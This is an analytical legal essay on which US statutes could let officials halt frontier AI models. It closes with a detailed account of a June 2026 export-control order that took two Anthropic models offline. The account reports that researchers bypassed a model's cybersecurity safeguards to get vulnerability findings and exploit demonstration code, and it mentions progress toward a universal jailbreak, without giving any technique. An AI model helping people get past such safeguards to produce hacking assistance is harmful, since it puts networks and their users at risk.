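The Communications Act of 1934 contains an emergency power with no foreign-source requirement. Section 706, codified as section 606 of title 47 (*Telecommunications*) of the U.S. Code, lets the president close certain communications equipment or place it under government control. The trigger for radio is very loose. The president must proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster" or another national emergency, and must deem the closure necessary for national security or defence. The Act does not define national emergency either.

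A warning about a dangerous model could meet that trigger, but the President may close only radio stations and certain devices. The devices must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this wording in 1951 to deal with transmitters that an enemy might use to find its way. Computers emit some radiation in that range, but a rack of AI chips would be no use as a navigational aid. The Institute for Law & AI considers whether the power could apply because some AI systems can help with navigation, and concludes that it is unlikely to be used.

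The power over wire communication looks more promising, because it lets the president close any "facility or station" for such communication, and a data centre has cables running into it. However, he must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States, and a dangerous American model is not a war. Disconnecting the data centre would cut off customers, but a training run that needed no outside connection could continue. To stop the run, he would have to persuade a court that the chips themselves were part of a facility for wire communication.

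*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considers whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act would let the government make American developers submit models for review. It dismisses both arguments in a few lines, as stretched readings that courts would probably reject. The wording of the statutes supports that conclusion, at least outside wartime.

Matthew Conaty, a former federal prosecutor, gives some reason for caution in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. The few decisions on wartime communications powers are mostly about a century old and defer heavily to the president. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review a claim that the president had abused such a power. Conaty also worries that,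 during a war, a president could slow down data centres by using his power to give some communications priority. The older cases would help a president defend a proclamation of a threat of war, but they would help him much less in arguing that a computer training a model is a navigational aid.

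## Public-health and hazard powers that let officials stop private activity

The Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act are poorly suited to stop orders because Congress wrote them for supply problems and foreign threats. Other federal laws exist specifically to stop dangerous private activity, though each covers only a particular kind of hazard. A mine inspector can immediately order miners out of a tunnel, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of airliner within hours. Neither official has to wait for the president to declare an emergency.

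| Statute | Trigger words | Who decides | Court first? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service Act, section 319 | A disease "presents a public health emergency", or one "otherwise exists" | Health secretary | No | 90 days, renewable |
| Public Health Service Act, section 361 | Rules "necessary" to stop communicable disease entering the country or crossing state lines | Health officials, in practice the CDC | No | No limit in the section |
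| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 6(c) | "Grave danger" to employees | Labor secretary | No | Until a permanent rule, due within six months |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13 | Danger of death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement can remove it | Federal judge, at the labor secretary's request | Yes | Five days if the employer had no notice; otherwise the judge decides |
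| Mine Act, section 107(a) | "Imminent danger" | Mine inspector | No | Until the danger ends or a review body lifts the order |
| Federal aviation law, 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c) | An "emergency" in air safety that "requires immediate action" | FAA administrator | No | No limit in the section |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 12 | "Imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury | Federal judge, at the safety commission's request | Yes | The judge decides |

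### Disease control and the eviction ban

A public health emergency declaration does not by itself stop private activity. Lewis and Adkins's *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act* treats section 319 as one of three frameworks whose declarations activate many other powers, along with the National Emergencies Act and the Stafford Act, which covers disaster relief. No law defines a public health emergency or says how severe one must be, according to the American Action Forum's *Primer Public Health Emergencies in the United States*. The health secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours of a declaration, according to *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). The secretary can renew the declaration without new evidence, because the U.S. Code (2011) allows renewal "on the basis of the same or additional facts".

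Once the declaration is in force, the secretary may "take such action as may be appropriate". The wording is broad, but the examples in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 247d* are grants, contracts and investigations. A secretary who feared that terrorists were using an AI model to make a pathogen might be able to declare an emergency and pay for vaccines, but would need another law to halt the model.

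Section 361 allows orders against private people without a declaration. Officials have mostly used it to quarantine infected people and to ban sales of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles, which can carry salmonella, in 1975. The power to detain people is narrower because it covers only diseases on a list set by executive order. The list printed in Title 42 of the U.S. Code includes cholera, plague, smallpox and Ebola.

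The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to stretch section 361 during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, Congress banned evictions from federally supported housing for 120 days. After that ban expired, the CDC banned evictions from all rented homes nationwide. The CDC's ban lapsed at the end of July 2021, and three days later the agency issued a new one for counties with substantial or high transmission. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in August, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021).

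The CDC had plenty of evidence. It argued that evicted tenants would crowd into shelters and relatives' homes while the Delta variant was spreading. It cited models in which the risk of infection was up to 30 per cent higher for some evicted people and those who took them in. It also cited studies that traced more than 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths to the lifting of state eviction bans.

The majority did not dispute any of these figures, but it ended the ban because it found no direct link between the measure and the disease. Section 361 lists measures such as fumigation, disinfection and the destruction of contaminated articles, which target the infection itself. An eviction spreads disease between states only if the tenant crosses a state line while infected. Under the major questions doctrine, the majority also required clearer authorization from Congress for a ban that covered at least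 80 per cent of the country. The government could name no limit on the power except the CDC's own view of what was necessary, and the justices asked whether the agency could also order free grocery deliveries. They cited the steel seizure case for the rule that the government may not act unlawfully even for good ends.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the section's list ends with "other measures" and that Congress had added the list to permit steps such as inspections, not to limit the agency to them. Everyone agreed that the CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a pause in evictions does. Congress had also extended the earlier eviction ban in a law that mentioned section 361.

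Breyer also responded to the landlords' claim, made to the Court earlier that summer, that falling case numbers left no health reason for the ban. In late June, fewer than 20 per cent of counties would have met the new order's criteria, but by late August more than 90 per cent did. Breyer thought this showed how little judges could presume to know about the pandemic's course. His argument is a good reason to trust officials tracking a fast-moving danger, but it did not help the CDC because the majority had ruled on the statute's wording, not the data.

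### Workplaces and the vaccine-or-test rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, can issue emergency standards that take effect on publication, without the usual public comment period. Under section 6(c), reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, the labor secretary must determine that employees face "grave danger" from harmful substances or "new hazards", and that the standard is needed to protect them. A court must accept the secretary's determinations if substantial evidence supports them.

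In November 2021 OSHA used this power to make larger employers require their staff either to get vaccinated or to wear masks and test weekly. The rule applied to roughly 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save over 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalisations in six months. In January 2022 the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend the rule in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (summarised in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*).

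This time the majority found that the rule lacked a connection with work. It held that the Act covers occupational hazards, and that COVID-19 was a "universal risk" that people also face outside their jobs. OSHA could regulate workplaces where the job itself created a special danger, but in half a century it had never issued a general public health measure. The majority declined to weigh the lives saved against the costs to employers because it considered that a task for elected officials.

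The dissenters replied that nothing in the Act limits OSHA to hazards found only at work. The virus was a new hazard that employees were catching on the job, and the dissenters thought the Court had replaced the judgement of responsible officials with its own. The labour law scholar Hyde, in *US Employers Can't Be Required to Test or Vaccinate for Covid*, calls the ruling "universally mocked", an exaggeration, since six justices supported it. He more plausibly predicts that later health, safety and environmental rules will meet similar trouble.

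Both agencies lost despite estimates of thousands of deaths. An agency trying to stop an AI model that had not yet hurt anyone would not have such estimates.

OSHA needs a court order to stop a dangerous practice at a single workplace. A judge may issue one under section 13, set out in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, if the practice could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement can deal with it. If the secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, a worker who may be injured as a result can sue to make the secretary act.

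### Mines, aircraft and products

Under section 107 of the Mine Act, in Title 30 of the U.S. Code, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area, except certain people such as those needed to fix the problem. The inspector doesn't need a judge's approval, but the order must describe the danger in writing. The operator has 30 days to ask the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, to lift the order, but neither the Commission nor a court may suspend it in the meantime.

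An inspector, Larry McDonald, issued one such order at an Alabama coal mine in August 2012. He raised his methane detector into a cavity in the roof and got a reading above 5 per cent, the concentration at which the gas can explode. Two other people's detectors showed the same, and he stopped work in the area. The company objected that an explosion was improbable because the vehicle that worried McDonald was out of service for repair and would have had to spark at just the right angle.

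In *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc*, Commissioner Patrick Nakamura upheld the inspector's order. The government only had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the inspector had reasonably concluded that an imminent danger existed, given what he knew or could readily find out. It did not have to put a percentage on the chance of an explosion. Two of Nakamura's colleagues would have required no ignition source once methane in a working area reached the explosive range. But in 1991 the Commission threw out an order about blind spots on diesel vehicles because the danger was not impending, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R*.

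The Mine Act also has a slower procedure for dangers that are not yet imminent. An inspector can start it after finding that existing technology cannot fix a condition and that nobody can give "reasonable assurance" that continued mining will not lead to imminent danger. The secretary must then investigate and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out of the mine. People who want to pause frontier AI development similarly argue that no known technique makes the models reliably safe and that no developer can promise that continuing will not end in disaster. A legislature could borrow the Act's wording, although officials might not have time for the hearing.

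The aviation power has the loosest trigger of the group. FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 46105* lets the FAA administrator issue orders without notice if the administrator is "of the opinion" that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action. The administrator must immediately begin a proceeding on the emergency. In March 2019, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash because wreckage and satellite data pointed to similarities with the first. Investigators had not yet established the cause. Officials can also act before any accident. During the government shutdown of late 2025, when air-traffic controllers were working without pay, the Department of Transportation's *Emergency Order establishing operating limitations on the use of navigable airspace* required certain airlines to cut scheduled domestic flights by 10 per cent.

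Makers of consumer products have more protection from hasty orders because the Consumer Product Safety Commission has to sue in a federal district court. The court can order a seizure or a recall if the product is imminently hazardous.

### An AI developer under these laws

As written, the aviation power is the broadest because it does not limit orders to airlines. If attackers were using a model to interfere with air-traffic control, the administrator could plausibly order the developer to cut off their access. An order to halt training because someone might someday use the model against aircraft would rest on the same kind of indirect reasoning that failed to justify the eviction ban in court.

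Section 361 has that problem too, because a model that helps people design pathogens is not a communicable disease. Someone would have to use the model, make the pathogen and release it before an infected person could carry the disease across a state line.

An uncontrolled model could count as a new hazard to a developer's employees under section 6(c). But the main fear about frontier models is harm to people outside the workplace, and the vaccine ruling limits OSHA to risks that come from work. OSHA would have grounds to act if a model were running laboratory equipment that could injure staff. A judge could then order the developer to stop using the model that way, but the order would not stop the training run.

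The product law applies at the release stage, if at all. The Commission would have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is an "article" sold to consumers and that it threatens physical injury, not just fraud or hacking.

A stop order would bind a few companies rather than the tens of millions of people covered by the two pandemic measures, so a court might not see a major question in it. The government would still have to show that a statute about disease, workplaces, mines, flights or household goods covers the model. The Institute for Law & AI's survey of existing powers that might support AI licensing lists none of these statutes, even though it deliberately includes far-fetched candidates. The nearest entry is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins.

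### A defined hazard, an inspector and a way out

Mine inspectors can act quickly partly because the danger of methane is well understood. The gas explodes at concentrations between 5 and 15 per cent. The law requires tests at each working place before every shift and every 20 minutes during it, and miners must leave when the reading reaches 1.5 per cent. Congress set the limit that low because methane can build up rapidly from there. This trend-based warning works because engineers agree on how the measurement relates to the explosion. Nobody has established a comparable relationship between an AI model's test scores and a catastrophe. Congress also had a long record of deaths as evidence. A methane explosion killed 78 men in West Virginia in November 1968, and the law with these limits passed within about a year.

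Mine inspectors also have the right to enter mines and test for hazards themselves. They spent an average of 224 hours at each coal mine in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the federal mine safety agency's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). McDonald found the gas with his own detector on a routine quarterly visit. No federal statute gives officials a similar right to enter an AI company and test an unreleased model, so the government would often depend on the company for evidence against it.

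The third requirement is a fast appeal. A pilot or airline that loses its certificate in an emergency order has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to decide whether there was an emergency, and the Board must answer within five days. The Mine Act also requires a prompt hearing, but in the Alabama case a judge did not rule until January 2014, 17 months after the order, and the Commission did not rule until 2015. Mine operators can tolerate such delays because they can ventilate the tunnel, and the order ends when an inspector finds that the danger has gone. An AI developer might have no equivalent remedy, because experts do not agree on what would prove a suspect model safe. A stop order on the model could easily outlast the appeal unless the statute set an expiry date.

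## The export-control order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model for the first time. It used export control, the law on what American companies may send abroad, rather than its powers over emergencies, industrial supply or hazards. It relied on a finding of "unacceptable risk" that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the technology. Nobody declared an emergency or sought a judge's approval, and both Anthropic models were offline worldwide within about five hours of the order.

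### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

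Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

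The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic left them up. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

### How a licence requirement became a shutdown

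Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Such letters are confidential and take effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. The department had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. In the passage Bloomberg quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties.

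The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817 of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security, including through interim controls. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export-control expert who said the department had never used this power before.

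The other ground was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which restricts exports to the military-intelligence agencies of China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries. Paragraph (b) allows the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, to tell a company it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that such an agency will use or obtain the item.

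That trigger is very loose. The regulation does not define how likely the diversion must be, how soon it must come or how sure the official must be, and it does not require proof that anything has already leaked. A mine inspector has to prove more to order miners out of a tunnel. But section 744.22 does require a risk involving foreign military intelligence, so an official could not use it solely out of fear that a model would escape its developer's control or help a criminal gang.

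Lutnick's letter also applied inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under section 734.13 of the same regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, letting an Indian engineer read controlled technical files in San Francisco counts as an export to India. The rule exempts U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents.

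Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A foreigner might have been using any American account, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, so it disabled both models for everyone. A developer that checked passports could have complied with the same order and kept its American customers.

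The order also did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and its American staff could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 internally. If Lutnick sent a similar letter about an unfinished model, he could bar foreign researchers from accessing its weights. That might badly slow a laboratory's work, but the training run could continue. Evidence of self-accelerating progress might help him argue that the weights were worth stealing, but export licensing would still not give him the power to halt research.

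### Whether using a model exports anything

Critics of the order argue that a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives nothing that export law controls. The user sends a prompt and gets back an answer computed on Anthropic's servers, where the weights and source code remain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that the bureau itself explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

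The bureau had taken much the same position on cloud software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using a program remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department needed new authority. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

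Defenders reply that export law has covered intangible things for decades. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, lists software, source code and electronic transmissions of unpublished technical data, and argues that the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled the question. The Commerce Department had also regulated exports of AI models under President Biden, as the export-control specialist Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk. But Biden's rule covered model weights, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.

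This reply does not answer the objection that the user receives no controlled item, tangible or intangible. It rebuts only the claim that export law is limited to physical goods. Hoefer, who is not hostile to controls, concedes that a model answering prompts in real time fits the existing categories "awkwardly".

The government has two better arguments. One concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of foreign laboratories doing this. If enough access lets a rival copy the capability, access starts to look like a transfer. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude it from the deemed-export rule.

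The other argument treats individual answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable. But it would justify controlling only certain answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick named no controlled item that the models would help to develop or use.

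The letter's geographic scope is also a difficulty, because section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries, while Lutnick's letter applied equally to a hospital in Toronto. Officials could answer that spies use front companies and disguise their location, so a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade, which may explain why they wanted a worldwide rule. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement this broad on these grounds.

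Three days after the order, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein judged that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told *Fortune* that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Both can be right, because the strength of the government's case depends on whose access is at issue. The case is strongest for foreign employees who could access the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. It is much weaker for ordinary customers, who were nearly everyone the shutdown affected. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later.

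### What officials knew

The Amazon report was the immediate evidence. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the demonstration. If those results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model without the bypass.

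Anthropic had an interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, also read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help that network defenders need every day. But Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not entirely independent. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company on 14 June.

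US officials already had reason to know that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect. On 9 June, Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a short initial test. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks and is far more serious than the narrow bypass that Anthropic said Amazon had found. US officials had also helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters. If the mere possibility of a serious bypass made the risk unacceptable, the government had evidence of that possibility three days before it acted.

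Officials also had an older worry about who had access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the *Washington Post* reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch of Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the firm, denied any link with China. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

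The customer list fits the legal trigger better than the Amazon report does. Section 744.22 is about technology reaching foreign military intelligence, and a suspect customer is direct evidence of that risk. A bypass is evidence that anyone could misuse the model, so officials have to infer the link to foreign military intelligence. Yet the administration's public case was almost entirely about the bypass.

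Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports could be accurate if Lutnick stated the legal conclusion without the facts behind it. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass.

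Much of the argument over the evidence can be explained by Hoefer's distinction between two questions officials can ask. One is whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, and the other is only whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's retests matter a great deal to the first question and hardly at all to the second. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the case for asking the second, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. But since nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, that approach would let the government restrict almost any of them. An administration official told Axios that models below Mythos's level were not national security threats, which suggests a threshold somewhere between the two approaches, but the regulation does not contain one.

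### Refusal or misunderstanding

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, gave its account on Saturday 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or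 pause access instead of dismissing the problem. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the problem was narrow and the government would not explain its decision. Before the launch, according to the company, its own staff, the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said no developer could make a model perfectly resistant, so it had aimed to make bypasses narrow or expensive and to catch people who used them. It said the government had shown it nothing that helped an attacker more than other public models did, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new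 model deployments".

The two accounts agree that Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down when the government asked, but they differ on how much warning it had. Officials described hours of talks early on Friday, while a source familiar with Anthropic said no one had told the company of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Anthropic eventually dealt with the bypass by training a new safeguard, which it almost certainly could not have done in 90 minutes, so its choice that afternoon was whether to withdraw the model. The administration's best argument is that Anthropic could have paused access for a weekend and disputed the demand afterwards. Anthropic's best response is that nobody had given it a written reason to disable a product that, by its own count, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

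Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Hegseth responded to the order by writing that "every passing day" proved him right. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dispute influenced Lutnick, because the confidential letter applied a trigger as broad as "unacceptable risk" and gave no facts.

### Twelve questions from Congress

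On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks twelve questions and requests answers by 26 June. The members asked what facts supported the finding of unacceptable risk, who had tested the model, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard. They asked when officials had first told Anthropic of their concern and what would persuade officials to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

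At a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. There had been no interagency review, and he said that an is-informed letter did not need one.

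Kessler's last answer is reasonable for section 744.22, which lets the bureau notify a company directly. It is less convincing for section 4817, the other ground in the letter, because the members asked how the government identifies an emerging technology. In S&P Global's account, he also gave no results from the government's evaluation. That omission is more interesting because, according to Anthropic, researchers from the same testing center examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

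*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes a standing procedure for future cases. Government testers would reproduce a reported bypass, try it on other companies' models, and judge how dangerous the unlocked abilities are and how many people could use the technique. Officials would then choose a proportionate response, from a patch to a full withdrawal. This procedure would have settled the main factual dispute of June 2026, but it might have taken longer than a day, and the officials who acted on 12 June evidently thought they could not wait.

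### Why the government lifted the order

On 26 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and found that appropriate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the approved list. Fable 5 stayed under export control, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This follows from the legal theory, because the risk of diversion depends on who has access, and officials can vet a hundred organisations more easily than the public.

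Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a letter dated 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick attributed the decision to the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models.

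By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models, share information about bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The new classifier alone does not explain the order's withdrawal very well. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the classifier blocked something harmless, and if the administration was right, other techniques would follow the one it blocked. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that "there is never a permanent, foolproof fix". He also warns that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other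 suppliers, so officials had a reason to end the order quickly in any case. The promises of access and cooperation probably mattered at least as much as the classifier, and release reviews without a statutory basis soon followed.

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models".

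## Government approval of model releases without a statute

A government can delay a model release without meeting any statutory trigger. An official asks a developer to wait, and the developer agrees, knowing what else the official could do. Kessler's reminder that companies now knew about the bureau's tools helps explain why such a request can work. Nobody makes a finding, so a court has nothing to review.

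Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $5 million a day, and an official asks it to hold the model back for ten days. Agreeing costs $50 million. The developer thinks that refusing carries a one-in-four risk of an export-control order, and that a court would take sixty days to strike the order down. Refusing costs $75 million on average, so even a developer certain of winning in court would expect to save money by agreeing. The official can therefore get the delay without any evidence about the model, as long as the threat is believable.

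### The June order and its thirty days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control order against Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the White House dropped that figure after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

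The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners. The order does not limit how long the model may then stay with those partners alone, so a developer could complete the review on time and still wait months to sell the model to the public.

Trump cited "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority and named no statute. An executive order can instruct federal agencies, but under *Youngstown* it cannot command a private company without a legal basis, so participation had to be voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing requirement, but they keep all their powers under other laws, and Lutnick used one of those powers ten days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive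 Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats section 3(c) as a prohibition on licensing, which goes further than the wording does. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue for a breach of section 3(c).

Trump's order mentions "new national security considerations" but no incident or test result. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too dangerous to release publicly, partly inspired an earlier proposal that Trump backed away from. The classified tests cover only hacking, so evidence that a model was speeding up AI research would not make it a covered model.

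The order names no penalty for refusing. It gave the agencies until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Anthropic therefore had no formal procedure to follow or refuse when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. But other developers could see from the June dispute that officials' reported approval before the launch had not protected Anthropic, and that the company had lost 18 days of sales by refusing to withdraw the model.

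### Who gets the model

Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which organisations got early access to their cybersecurity models, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide who got access to the newest models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts. Another said the decisions would go through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House had launched that week.

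Those reports go well beyond the June order, which tasks the clearinghouse with coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order lets developers "collaborate" with officials in selecting partners, but developers who do so can still disagree with the officials.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that testing and meetings were "voluntary" and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial and the reports could both be accurate if companies formally decide after hearing which decision officials would accept. The best evidence that officials were influencing releases was OpenAI's public statement in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, that it would limit new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests. The administration had asked it to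 restrict GPT-5.6. CNBC mentioned no test result behind the request and no company that had refused such a request.

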